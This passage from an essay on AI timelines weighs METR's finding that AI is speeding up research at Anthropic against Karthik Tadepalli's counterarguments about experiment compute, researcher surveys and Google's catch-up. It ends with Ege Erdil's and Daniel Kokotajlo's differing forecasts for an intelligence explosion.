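If AI's contribution really went from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the extra speed more than tripled in six months. The growing case in the table, where the extra speed doubles every year, would then underestimate the growth. Cotra argues that as models improve, they will probably speed up researchers more and more, and that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

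METR also found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, based partly on evidence that isn't public. A forecaster who uses only public data leaves out information, even if it is second-hand.

### The case for giving it light weight

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they imply. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins with the gap between automating AI research and automating everything else. People who expect AGI late usually think progress will stall in that gap, either for lack of data from other fields or because the work is hard to specify. METR studied only what happens before the gap, so its findings give no reason for people who doubted that automated research would quickly lead to AGI to change their minds.

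Tadepalli next points to experiment compute, which METR did not rule out as a cause. In Redwood Research's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its old trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift. He thinks Anthropic has almost certainly increased experiment compute, since more productive researchers can make better use of it.

He also doubts that the researchers are as productive as they say. If AI made each one seven times as fast, then under Redwood's assumptions Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best models. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up only 30% of the team's compute to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. If the pace of research scales with compute to the power 0.45, losing 30% of compute cuts the pace to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of what it was. Researchers would have to work about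 1.3 times as fast to make up for that, and a speedup of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

That calculation understates AI's total help because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, already contributed. It more fairly measures what models have added since then, the period when Anthropic's progress is supposed to have doubled. OpenAI and Anthropic are different companies, but a sevenfold gain at one and a 30% gain at the other would need explaining.

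Tadepalli also cites Google's recovery as evidence. Many observers had dismissed Google DeepMind because its internal models seemed weaker, but its latest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks. If better internal models were the main source of progress, the leading laboratories should have pulled further ahead. The argument is somewhat weaker if ideas spread quickly between companies or if Google's internal models were better than outsiders thought.

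### Where the two cases differ

The argument about experiment compute bears more on what caused the speed-up than on the near-term date. At 1.9 times the old pace, the six-year milestone is 3.2 years away whether AI or chips caused the speed-up. The cause matters for later progress because a company can move compute into experiments only until it runs out of other uses to take it from, which points to the fading case, while help from AI could keep growing, which points to the other case. But if Anthropic moved the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI is partly responsible for the compute's effect, and the two causes would be hard to separate.

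Tadepalli's argument about other kinds of work matters more for AGI forecasts. A forecaster should give the audit and the trends heavy weight when predicting the automation of AI research, because that is close to what they measure. Forecasting AGI also requires estimating how long it would then take to automate the rest of cognitive work, and Anthropic's evidence provides almost no information about that. A forecaster who thinks this remaining step takes months will reach dates like Kokotajlo's, while one who thinks it takes a decade can accept METR's findings in full and still expect AGI in the late 2030s.

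Ege Erdil, one of the economists who estimated the returns to research, holds roughly this view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two still agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.
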